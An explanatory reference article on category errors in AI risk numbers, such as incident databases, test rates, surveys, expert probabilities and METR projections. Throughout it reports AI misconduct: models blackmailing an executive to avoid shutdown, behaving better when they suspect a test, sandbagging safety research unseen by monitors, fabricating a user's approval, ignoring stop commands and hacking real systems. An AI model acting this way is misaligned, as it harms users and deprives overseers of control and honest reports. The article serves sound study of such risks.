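# Category errors when combining different kinds of numbers in AI risk arguments

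## The kinds of numbers in AI risk arguments

People who argue about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) cite very different kinds of numbers: counts from databases of accidents and abuses, results from tests of AI models, survey results, experts' estimates of how likely a disaster is, and projections of past trends. Treating one kind as another is a category error, for example reading a count of news reports as a measure of how often AI harms people. People make this mistake whether they think the risk is high or low.

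### Five kinds

An incident count is the number of events that a database recorded under its own definition and search methods. The OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically searches news sources in many languages. The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026), a yearly collection of data from Stanford University's institute for AI research, lists 435 incidents from this monitor for January 2026.

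A test rate is the share of trials in which a model showed some behaviour during a designed test. Stanford HAI gives results from KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions that tests whether language models can tell belief from knowledge. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 98.2% correctly when the beliefs were true and 64.4% correctly when users stated a false belief of their own.

Self-reports are survey answers that people or organisations give about their own experience or opinions. In a 2025 survey by Stanford's AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey, 18% of organisations rated their own response to AI incidents as excellent, down from 28% the year before.

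An expert probability is a number from 0 to 1, usually written as a percentage, that measures how strongly an expert expects an event. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes one from the head of alignment science (research on making AI systems behave as people intend) at the AI company Anthropic. The researcher wrote about the chance of AI killing all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

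The last kind of number is a projection, a value for the future computed from a model whose assumptions are not themselves observations. The research group METR (2026) tests AI systems on tasks, mostly in software, and estimates their time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a system completes with a stated success rate, often 50%. It found that time horizons at the frontier had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If that pace holds, time horizons will double about 2.8 times (365/131) in a year, growing by a factor of 2^2.8, or roughly 7. The 131-day doubling time summarises tests that METR ran, but the sevenfold growth is a projection because it also depends on the assumption that the pace will hold.

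Many of these figures are percentages, which makes them look more alike than they are. One Stanford HAI page of highlights lists 17% growth in AI governance roles and the 17% of organisations that reported no influence from regulation in 2024. It also lists 22% as the lowest hallucination rate (roughly, how readily a model states falsehoods with confidence) among 26 models in a test. These percentages measure growth in a count, a share of respondents, and a success or failure rate in a test, while the Anthropic researcher's 10% is a degree of expectation. Only growth can exceed 100%, as it does when a count triples. A researcher could list the respondents behind a survey share or the trials behind a test rate, but there is no set of worlds in which to count how often AI killed everyone, so the 10% can't be checked in that way.

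### Ryle's visitor

In *Descartes' myth*, the opening chapter of *The Concept of Mind*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1949) describes a foreigner visiting Oxford or Cambridge. After his hosts show him colleges, libraries, playing fields, museums and offices, he asks where the University is. They have to explain that the University is the way all of these fit together, not another institution alongside them. The visitor had put the University in the same class as its parts, which Ryle called a category-mistake. He used the term to criticize the doctrine that a mind is a second thing housed inside a body.

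A projection of next year's time horizon consists of past measurements, a curve fitted to them, and the assumption that the curve will continue. A reader who sees the measured and projected points on one chart and treats them all as findings is making a category error.

Two of Ryle's shorter examples also apply to AI risk arguments. A shopper who buys one glove for each hand cannot list the pair as a third purchase. Similarly, an argument that lists test results cannot count a projection computed from those results as additional evidence. That would be double counting, which means treating two numbers as separate evidence when one partly derives from the other or both rest on the same source. Ryle also thought it a poor joke to say that the tide, people's hopes and the average age at death are all rising. A columnist who writes that incidents, time horizons and alarm are all rising combines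 different senses of "rising" in much the same way, usually unintentionally.

This use of "category error" goes some way beyond the original idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* credits Ryle with the term but doesn't define it, because no proposed definition works well, and says it is unclear how his argument about the mind relates to textbook cases such as "The number two is blue". Many philosophers hold that such sentences are meaningless. Sentences about incident counts and expert probabilities are meaningful and often true, and the error is in inferring one from the other. This error is also harder to notice. "The number two is blue" sounds odd at once, but a sentence that joins 8% of organisations to a 2% chance of catastrophe doesn't, and 8 and 2 make 10 whatever they are percentages of.

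### Five questions to ask of any number

A reader can usually tell the kinds apart by asking what a number counts, over which population and period, under what conditions, how it was produced, and what could show it wrong. The first three answers specify the target quantity, the thing in the world the number is supposed to describe.

It is easy to overlook that two forecasts on the same topic may be for different events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) opens by illustrating how widely forecasts vary. It cites a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades, which it attributes to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and then experts' forecasts of an AI-related catastrophe, 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The first figure is for extinction, while the others are for catastrophe, which on any ordinary reading is a broader event and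 so more likely. The gap between Amodei and the experts is therefore probably wider than it looks from the percentages.

It is just as easy to misstate the period a probability covers, even for someone criticizing the number. Shendruk objects that the Anthropic researcher's 10% has no data behind it. That is a fair criticism of a figure that sounds like a statistic, but it isn't evidence that the danger is larger or smaller. Her article quotes the researcher's words "within the next decade" and then restates the claim as a chance of destruction "by 2030". A decade from September 2026 ends in 2036. The restatement applies the same probability to less than half the time, which makes it a much more alarming claim than the researcher's.

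Measurement conditions matter most for test rates. In one hallucination test reported by Stanford HAI, the 15 leading models introduced false information into summaries of news articles at rates between 1.8% and 5.4%. In another, 26 models answered 6,000 knowledge questions in fields such as law and health, and their rates ranged from 22% to 94%. Stanford HAI warns that the two scales are not directly comparable, but both are called "hallucination rate", so a hurried writer could cite either one as the general rate at which AI makes things up.

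A number can also depend on how it was produced. In January 2026, METR raised its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon from 138 minutes to 214, a 55% increase, after changing its set of tasks and its testing software, even though the model was the same. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the new tasks and to chance variation between runs.

The kinds of numbers differ most on the last question, what could show a number wrong. An auditor can find an event that a database missed. A laboratory can repeat a test, and a company's records can contradict its survey answers. But if humanity is alive and well in 2036, that will not refute somebody who gave extinction a 10% chance, and if humanity is extinct, nobody will be left to check the forecast. Projections fall in between, because they can be tested later if someone can still take the measurement. METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's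 Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, and sevenfold growth would take that to about 37 hours. Yet METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A November 2026 METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

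### Randomness and ignorance

Some problems with expert probabilities arise because a single percentage hides a distinction. Lohn (2026) illustrates this distinction with a die in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI wipes out humanity). Someone is about to roll a six-sided die but has seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank.

Three of the six sides are in view, one with a star and two blank. The evidence allows this person to be 1/6 confident that a star will come up, because one side certainly has a star. Going by the sides in view, the likelihood of a star is 1/3. The plausibility of a star is 4/6, because only the two blanks are ruled out. The three fractions answer different questions, so none can stand in for another. Lohn calls the 1/6 Belief and the 4/6 Plausibility, and the gap between them, 3/6, is ignorance. Being 1/6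 confident of a star does not make the person 5/6 confident of a blank, because only two sides are known to be blank.

The 1/3 in the middle depends on the assumption that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones. If each hidden side instead has an even chance of carrying a star, the expected number of stars is 1 + 3 × 1/2 = 2.5, and the probability becomes 2.5/6, or about 42%. We would have to turn the die over to learn which assumption is right, because no calculation can settle it.

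With a die, randomness is not knowing which side will land face up, and ignorance is not knowing what is on the sides. Repeated rolls help with randomness because they show how often a given symbol comes up. But the experiments AI researchers can run often differ from the situations they want to predict. Lohn cites one experiment in which models kept up a deception 85% of the time and another in which they recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. More runs would make these percentages more precise, but would not show how a real crisis will develop or how far leaders will defer to a machine's advice.

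An expert who gives a single probability combines both kinds of uncertainty in it. In Lohn's scheme, the probability equals C/(C + N), where C is the expert's certainty that catastrophe will occur, N is the certainty that it will not, and whatever remains up to 1 is ignorance. An expert with C = 0.25 and N = 0.75 claims no ignorance and arrives at 25%, while an expert with C = 0.001 and N = 0.003 admits to almost total ignorance and arrives at the same figure. A policymaker who hears only "25%" cannot tell the two apart. Lohn recommends asking separately about the evidence for and against catastrophe, but concedes that the rules for combining the answers can give strange and conflicting results. Policymakers can still keep the distinction between probability and ignorance even if Lohn's arithmetic is not widely adopted.

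### Weak evidence and legitimate combinations

Evidence can be weak without involving a category error, because it can be the right kind of evidence but too scarce or too noisy. METR's time horizon estimate of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 is weak in this way. Its interval ran from 170 to 729 minutes, and METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. More tasks would make the estimate more reliable. Reading the 320 minutes as how long the model can work unsupervised, however, is a category error. METR explicitly rejects this reading, since the time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take humans. More tasks would make the number more precise without correcting this error.

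A rough check is to imagine having a hundred times as much data of the same sort. If the argument would still fail, it probably contains a category error. If it would then work, the evidence was merely weak.

Numbers of different kinds can legitimately be combined if the link between the inputs and the result is stated. A category error omits that link and leaves the reader to assume it. METR's time horizon is a legitimate combination of task lengths and success rates. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled human, records how often the AI system succeeds at it, and fits a curve that predicts success from task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A rate is a simpler example, since it is a count divided by the number of occasions on which the event could have happened. An expert can also use test results to revise a probability, as long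 as the expert can explain why the results bear on the event and roughly how much.

### A specimen

The incident and survey figures in the following paragraph come from Stanford HAI, the trend from METR, and the probability from the Forecasting Research Institute.

> *This is an example paragraph written for this reference.* The dangers of AI are growing on every measure. Recorded incidents rose by 55% in a single year, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, and 8% of surveyed organisations report AI incidents of their own. The length of task that AI systems can complete has been doubling every 131 days, so it will grow another sevenfold within a year. Experts already put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 2% by 2050. Therefore the true risk is well above 2%, and it is multiplying every year.

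A writer who thought the alarm was overblown could use the same figures in a different tone to argue that: only 362 incidents came to light in a year, only 8% of organisations report any, the doubling concerns little more than software exercises, and even the experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2050 at just 2%.

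## Incident counts and rates measured in tests

The example paragraph opens with a rise from 233 recorded incidents to 362, which looks like its most reliable statistic. The counts come from the AI Incident Database, an open collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Whether the rise means AI became more dangerous depends on how the database's editors find cases and decide which count as separate incidents, and on how much more people used AI in the second year.

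### How three counts are made

Editors at the AI Incident Database review submissions and decide whether AI played a large enough part in each case. Stanford HAI says this process improves the records, but notes that additions are slow and that coverage leans towards English-language media and highly visible cases. The editors also keep adding cases to earlier years, so the count of 233 incidents for 2024 isn't final.

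The OECD's monitor instead uses software to group news reports about the same event and explain why the event qualifies. It counted 435 incidents for January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database counted for all of 2025. Wider searching explains part of the gap, and a broad definition probably explains more of it. One OECD entry is about job cuts at the bank Barclays, which had shrunk its workforce by 5% as AI made some of its work more efficient. An economist may well want that case in the data, but a reader who takes "AI incident" to mean a malfunction would not expect it.

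The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, built a third count from social media posts about scheming, which it defines as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what an AI system's developers or users intend. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included either an image or a link to a shared chat. They collected 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A cheap language model, told to keep anything borderline, discarded 94.6% of the posts and left 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9.

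Posts counted only if they scored at least 5. A 5 requires a transcript or screenshot that clearly shows behaviour that looks misaligned, covert or both, and for which a scheming-related explanation is more plausible than a mundane one. The evidence may still be partial, the behaviour minor or the source somewhat doubtful. In all, 895 posts met the threshold, and merging duplicates left 698 "scheming-related" incidents. An incident can qualify without any concealment, for example when an AI agent openly ignores an instruction.

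The total depends heavily on the threshold. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a threshold of 6 would have left 182. None scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that incident, an AI agent offered code to a widely used software project and, after a volunteer rejected it, published a blog post shaming the volunteer. Citing the 183,420 posts that passed the first filter as cases of scheming would overstate CLTR's count by a factor of 263.

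To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts by hand. The researchers measured agreement with a statistic on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The experts scored 0.70 with each other, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 with their consensus. This is good agreement across the whole scale, but the statistic penalises large disagreements much more heavily than small ones. A model could therefore score well while often confusing 4s with 5s, and the boundary between 4 and 5 determines what is counted.

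CLTR's most widely repeated finding was that incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. That is an increase by a factor of 4.9, while posts that passed the first filter increased only by a factor of 1.7. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say the rise could also reflect more capable models, wider use of AI agents and changes in what people report, and they do not conclude that models became 4.9 times as inclined to scheme. They also acknowledge that some screenshots may be fake, that scheming is hard to distinguish from incompetence, and that X over-represents technology professionals. According to Eastern Eye (2026), software developers posted most of the cases that CLTR recorded in 2026.

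CLTR has continued the count as its Loss of Control Observatory. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Observatory's August findings, gives 158 incidents for June and 306 for July. The count nearly doubled in large part because June was quiet. July averaged 9.9 incidents a day, below the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. The 30 days to 7 August set a record of 11.3 a day, but this was only about 8% above March. A writer could therefore describe the same summer as "almost double June" or "slightly above March". The article's headline dates the 1,664 incidents to 2026, but the text gives only an end date, 9 August, so a reader can't safely turn the total into a monthly average.

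### What editors' choices do to a count

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026. At least 15 of them concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Reports of manipulated media around an election there prompted Atherton to read the local press and then work backwards through older cases. As a result, 14 of the 25 entries that the roundup groups under political and civic influence operations are about Kosovo.

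Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs in a country, because they "partly reflect what was researched and processed" in those months. The search was still worth doing because it preserved cases that the international press had mostly ignored. But an equally thorough search in another small country might find just as many cases, so until someone does one, a low count there is little evidence that AI does less harm.

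The date a case is added can also differ from the date it happened. The same batch includes a wrongful arrest from 2021 and an alleged fuel-pricing scheme from 2022. Many of the "148 new incidents in three months" did not happen in those months.

Even within one database, incidents of very different sizes each add one to the total. One of the 148 entries concerns a single fake image of a Kosovo politician meeting the president of Serbia. Another covers more than 8,000 Discord users whom an automated moderation system reportedly banned by mistake, and a third covers a scam network that used 15,500 web domains.

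Two entries in the OECD's monitor each count a news story as one incident. When newspapers covered CLTR's study of nearly 700 cases in March, the monitor grouped more than a dozen of their articles into a single incident, OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026). The software classed all but one of the listed articles as reports of an incident. It classed the remaining article, about the same study, as a hazard because it found no direct harm reported there. In August the monitor also logged coverage of the Observatory's July figure as one incident, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

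Adding the databases together would also count some events more than once. In one AI Incident Database entry, an agent built with the OpenClaw framework reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, despite commands to stop. CLTR's examples include an OpenClaw agent that deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails while ignoring repeated commands to stop. These appear to be the same event. If so, it is one of the AI Incident Database's cases, one of CLTR's 698, and part of the single OECD entry about CLTR's study.

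Some sources that look like separate counts reuse another source's reports. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a tool that uses language models to sort reports from the AI Incident Database into categories. The categories may be useful, but citing the tracker and the database as two independent signs of rising harm would count the same reports twice.

### The missing denominator

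Suppose the AI Incident Database had been compiled using the same search methods in both years. We would still need to divide each year's count by the amount of use in that year to learn whether the 55% rise means AI became more dangerous to use. If use doubled, incidents per use fell by about 22%, because 1.55/2 is about 0.78. If use grew by less than 55%, incidents per use rose.

In practice the share of harmful events that reach a database changes too. The number of recorded incidents can be written as

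N = U × h × d

where U is the number of uses, h is the number of harmful events per use, and d is the share of those events that the database records. The database supplies N and nothing else. The same 55% rise is compatible with very different changes in h:

| Assumed change in use (U) | Assumed change in share recorded (d) | Implied change in harm per use (h) |
|---|---|---|
| up 20% | none | up 29% |
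| up 20% | down 20% | up 62% |
| doubles | none | down 22% |
| doubles | up 20% | down 35% |

These assumptions are only illustrations. Some rows fit the view that AI is getting safer and others fit the view that it is getting more dangerous, but the database can't be cited as evidence for either.

CLTR's growth figure has the same gap. Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that measuring a model's propensity to scheme would require the number of interactions in which it could have schemed but did not, which their method can't supply. Dividing by the number of posts about scheming doesn't fill this gap, because it helps correct for how much people discuss scheming but not for how many agents they run.

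What a rate measures also depends on its denominator. The OECD notes on its monitor's page that AI incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even as their number has risen. That share describes news coverage, and a large increase in articles about data centres and share prices would lower it without making any AI system safer.

Total harm can rise even when the rate per use falls. If harm per use halves while use triples, total harm rises by half. Someone deciding whether to use a chatbot should care about the rate, but a regulator or a hospital, which has to deal with every case, should also care about the total.

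Software security is a useful comparison because people there track both the number of flaws and the share that attackers exploit. Clubic (2026), in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, reports that the number of flaws recorded by mid-November 2026 passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, so a typical flaw is about as likely to be exploited as before, and the doubled count doesn't mean that it is twice as dangerous. But the total number of exploited flaws still rises, because 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400, while 1.4% of less than half as many is under 700.

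Crash figures for driverless cars come closer to a proper rate. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. This result has a defined event, a count of miles and a comparison group, but it is the company's own analysis and depends on how the company chose the human drivers for comparison.

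The AI Incident Database also lists incidents involving these cars, but not the miles they drove, so a critic can't calculate a rate from its entries. The May to July batch contains at least six Waymo entries, including a car that drove onto light-rail tracks and another that a flood swept into a waterway. Waymo counts only injury crashes, so its 82% figure may leave out a robotaxi that obstructs an ambulance. The two sources measure different things about the same fleet, so quoting one doesn't refute the other.

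### What counts can establish

Incident counts are still useful. A single authentic case from ordinary use refutes the claim that a behaviour occurs only in laboratories, and no denominator is needed. CLTR's collection contains many candidates. In one, a Gemini coding agent that was supposed only to plan reportedly launched a second agent with permission to make changes. In another, Claude wrote itself a message approving the release of a website, acted on it, and then told the user that they had given the approval.

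Such cases usually provide stronger evidence of what a system did than of why it did it. CLTR's material includes a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud division after an AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate an environment. The tool almost certainly caused damage, but it is less clear whether it was scheming. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that poor comprehension could explain the more severe harms they found. The outage therefore supports the claim that agents can take down important systems, but it doesn't prove scheming.

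Counts can also give early warning. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their work to the reporting of near misses in aviation, which draws attention to a weakness before it causes a crash. A count can serve this purpose even if it misses most events, as long as it keeps missing them in roughly the same way. CLTR used one search and one scoring rule for the whole period and compared the result with the growth in talk about scheming, so increased talk alone probably doesn't explain the 4.9-fold rise. Increased use of agents might, since several popular agentic models and the OpenClaw framework came out during the study. Emergency planners would want to know about that too, because more agents with access to people's files means more chances for damage even if each agent behaves exactly as before.

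Low counts deserve the same scrutiny as high ones. The AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the incidents that CLTR found on X. Shaffer Shane and colleagues attribute this to the fact that such databases depend on news, which favours cases with a clear human story and misses cases such as an agent quietly corrupting somebody's code. Searching X misses incidents too, because many users never post and many companies forbid it. Anyone who argues that AI must be fairly safe because only 362 incidents came to light in a year is mistaking the number of incidents found for the number that occurred.

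### Rates in designed tests

The denominator of a test rate is the number of trials. The tester chooses the situations in those trials, so the denominator doesn't measure how often such situations arise outside the test.

The Anthropic study *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright, Larson et al., 2025) gave 16 leading models control of a fictional company's email. Each model could read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of trials, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The researchers acknowledged that they had built the scenario to leave the models little choice except to fail at their goal or do harm. They knew of no such case in real use.

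Claude Opus 4's 96% blackmail rate is the probability of blackmail given the test scenario. To estimate how often a deployed model blackmails someone this way across all real tasks, we would have to multiply that rate by the share of tasks that present a similar situation. If that share is 1 in 10,000, the estimate is about 1 in 10,400 tasks, and if it is 1 in 10 million, about 1 in 10.4 million. The test result is the same in both calculations, so it can't be used to choose between them. It would therefore be a category error to write that Claude Opus 4 "blackmails users 96% of the time".

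It would be equally wrong to dismiss the result because the scenario is artificial. An artificial scenario doesn't show how often such a situation arises, but that doesn't mean it never does, since a model that does billions of tasks will be given some strange ones.

A model that shows no harmful behaviour in 100 trials could easily still misbehave in 1% or 2% of similar situations. If its true rate of harmful behaviour were p, the chance of seeing none in 100 trials would be (1 − p)^100, which falls to 5% only when p reaches about 3%. Over a million similar situations, a 1% rate would mean about 10,000 cases of harmful behaviour.

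Testers' choices also matter in gentler tests. Stanford HAI describes INTIMA, a 2025 test of how chatbots respond to people seeking companionship. Its designers wrote 368 prompts to evoke such responses, and they class each reply as reinforcing companionship, maintaining boundaries or neutral. Reinforcing replies include pretending to be human and drawing the user away from other relationships. They outnumbered boundary-maintaining replies in tests of four models, including o3-mini and Claude-4. The results show how those models tend to answer lonely people, at least in single exchanges, but not what share of all chatbot conversations encourage dependence, because most people who open a chatbot want something else, like help with an email.

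Using real conversations would not automatically fix this. Stanford HAI also describes a study of more than 35,000 conversation excerpts from an online community of people who use Replika, a companion app. The excerpts come from real exchanges, but users chose which ones to post. The denominator in the Replika study therefore depends on what those users posted, just as the denominator in INTIMA depends on what the test's designers included.

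Test results also depend on whether testers try to make a model fail. On AILuminate, a safety test, several leading models earned ratings of "Good" or "Very Good" under normal use. When testers tried to trick the models into unsafe answers, every model they tested did worse. Neither result measures a model's safety in general. The right weighting of the two depends on what share of the model's users try to trick it, which differs between a school and a criminal forum.

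### Comparing like with like

Test rates are most informative when the tester changes only one thing. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) describes such a test. Staff had noticed the company's GPT-6 Astra model abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles when it helped with some safety research. OpenAI investigated by giving the model matched coding tasks, presented either as safety research or as research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version.

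Neither number is a real-world frequency, and both would have been higher on easier tasks. But difficulty, tools and grading were matched across the two versions, so they can't easily explain the six-percentage-point gap. The description of the work apparently changed how well the model did it. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap, which makes it less likely that the safety version was harder.

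OpenAI can infer that this model has a problem that wasn't noticeable in the earlier one, which is enough to justify looking for the cause. But the six points are specific to these tasks, and a different set might produce two points or twenty, so the result doesn't show that Astra silently ruins 6% of the world's safety research.

The study also shows how observations and tests can support each other without being added together. Staff anecdotes established that something odd was happening. They could not show that the subject of the research was responsible, but the matched tasks could. OpenAI's automated monitors mostly missed the behaviour, so counting their alerts would have made it seem that there was little to worry about.

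### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell when it is being tested may well behave differently elsewhere, though testers usually assume that it doesn't. In a further experiment, Lynch and colleagues told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real before acting. It used blackmail 55.1% of the time when it concluded that the situation was real, and 6.5% of the time when it concluded that it was in a test.

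The measured rate then depends on how convincing the test is. If the model spots the test in half of the trials, the overall rate is 0.5 × 6.5% + 0.5 × 55.1%, or about 31%. If it spots the test in nine trials out of ten, the rate drops to about 11%, even though the model is the same. If a developer reports that a new model's rate has fallen from 31% to 11%, the new model may behave better, or it may only be better at spotting tests.

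These figures do not prove that recognising the test caused the better behaviour. The model sorted the trials itself, and whatever led it to call a trial real may also have made blackmail more tempting. A stronger experiment would vary the scenario's realism while keeping the temptation fixed. This is difficult because the details that make a scenario tempting often also make it look staged.

CLTR presents its real-world data as a way around this problem, because ordinary users aren't running experiments. That is mostly right, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues found several posts in which a model's reasoning treated ordinary use as a test. In one, Gemini's reasoning included the line "If the user is testing me, I need to crush this." Such reasoning can distort behaviour outside tests too, so incident data are not entirely free of the problem.

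Believing that nothing around it is real does not always make a model more careful. The model may do things it would otherwise avoid, as several companies discovered in the summer of 2026.

### Tests that reached real systems

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

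Sources disagree on whether these cases are incidents or test results. CLTR's rules exclude anything that happens in an experiment, so it would not count these cases however serious they were. The AI Incident Database is more inclusive, and Atherton lists "evaluation contexts" among the settings covered by its group for agents and cybersecurity. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, classes three recent cases involving OpenAI and Anthropic models as loss-of-control incidents, including one in which a Claude agent manipulated people during testing permitted by the UK's AI Security Institute.

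The totals are easy to confuse because they cover different but overlapping sets of incidents. The summer briefing from CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, mentions three incidents that Anthropic had reported by then. IST's three include one involving an OpenAI model. Anthropic's later total of four leaves out a separate case that UK government testers reported. Adding three, three and four to get ten would count some incidents more than once.

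These cases are best classed as incidents that began as tests. Calling the break-ins "only a test" overlooks the organisations whose systems Claude entered, which were not taking part in an experiment. An incident database should therefore count each case once and record that it began in a test. The cases also show that a model can attack real companies while acting on the assumption, perhaps a convenient one, that it is in an exercise.

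The four cases don't provide a test rate. To calculate one, Anthropic would have to divide them by the number of runs in which a model had a route to outside systems. That rate would apply to tests in which a laboratory tells a model that nothing is real but leaves it able to reach real systems. It would have little relevance to ordinary use, because users rarely set their agents to break into computers, let alone tell them that the computers are imaginary.

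## What organisations, workers and the public report in surveys

Many companies keep quiet when an AI system goes wrong, so incident databases miss those failures. Surveys can ask companies about them, but the answers are self-reports, which directly measure only what respondents were able and willing to say.

Respondents may have forgotten an event or never heard of it. People who agree to answer may differ from those who don't. Respondents may understand a word like "incident" or "productivity" differently from whoever wrote the question, and they may have an interest in the answer, like a manager rating their own department. A larger sample doesn't remove these errors, because the additional responses are subject to them too.

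The choice of respondents and wording can change a figure severalfold. Wilkinson (2026), in *McKinsey's State Of AI*, cites a McKinsey survey in which 88% of respondents said their organisations regularly used AI. *Stanford AI Index 2026, LLM-assisted survey analysis, and AI adoption* (2026) cites a Federal Reserve note that put adoption at about 18% of US firms at the end of 2025. The two figures need not conflict, because the first is a share of survey respondents and the second is a share of firms, with small and large firms counted equally.

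### The organisations behind a percentage

In the survey by the AI Index and McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting AI incidents was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, although the example paragraph lists this figure among growing dangers. Among affected organisations, the share that had three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Stanford HAI describes the results as an increase in incidents, while McKinsey, its partner in the survey, calls the frequency of incidents stable.

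The 50% is based on very few organisations. According to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), about 500 organisations answered between December 2025 and January 2026. The 8% that reported incidents are therefore about 40 organisations, and half of those is about 20. The count can be estimated more closely because few whole numbers fit all the published percentages. If McKinsey did not weight the answers, 38 organisations reported incidents in 2025 and 64 did in 2024. The 2024 survey covered more than 750 leaders, according to McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*.

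| Incidents reported | Organisations in 2024 (estimated) | Organisations in 2025 (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 27 (42%) | 11 (29%) |
| 3–5 | 19 (30%) | 19 (50%) |
| 6–9 | 8 (13%) | 5 (13%) |
| 10 or more | 7 (11%) | 3 (8%) |
| Unknown | 3 (5%) | 0 (0%) |

On this estimate, the number of organisations reporting three to five incidents was 19 in both years. If the share had stayed at 30%, the smaller 2025 group would have included about 11 such organisations, so the rise reflects a difference of about eight organisations. Even if both samples were random, the true change could be between about 1 and 40 percentage points.

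The average number of incidents per affected organisation hardly changed, from about 4.0 in 2024 to 4.2 in 2025, if we take the middle of each band and count "10 or more" as 10. A few organisations with hundreds of incidents could change these averages substantially, but "stable" is the better summary of the published bands. The fall in organisations rating their own response as excellent, from 28% to 18%, is just as unreliable, because only organisations with incidents gave that rating and the percentages are consistent with a fall from 18 organisations to 7.

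McKinsey's respondents were directly responsible for, or had expertise in, AI governance, risk or investment, so they were well placed to know about incidents, but many were in effect assessing their own work. In 2025 another 5% didn't know whether their organisation had had an incident, so the true share of those surveyed whose organisation had one could be as high as 13%, even if everyone else answered correctly.

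The survey results can't confirm or refute the 55% rise in the AI Incident Database, because the two sources cover different events. A company may tell McKinsey about a failure that no journalist hears of. Stanford HAI's examples of incidents include romance scammers who used deepfakes to impersonate the Chinese actor Jin Dong, but the victims were individuals and the survey had no respondents in China. If the share of organisations with incidents had risen by 55%, from 8% to about 12%, a survey of this size would probably have detected it. The results are therefore modest evidence against a rise of that size in the share of affected organisations, but the database doesn't measure that share.

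### Developers who felt faster

Outsiders can seldom check a company's account of its incidents, but they can check programmers' estimates of their own speed by timing them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at METR in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The trial randomised whether they could use AI on each task. The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Their later estimate was off by nearly 40 percentage points and had the direction of the effect wrong.

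The 19% slowdown applies to tools from the first half of 2025, so it isn't a current figure. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

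METR considers even these results unreliable, and probably too low. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

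Withholding a single task from a trial can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference, and a tenth that it shortens from 20 hours to 2. Across all ten, AI cuts the work from 38 hours to 20. If the developer withholds the tenth task, the trial shows no effect.

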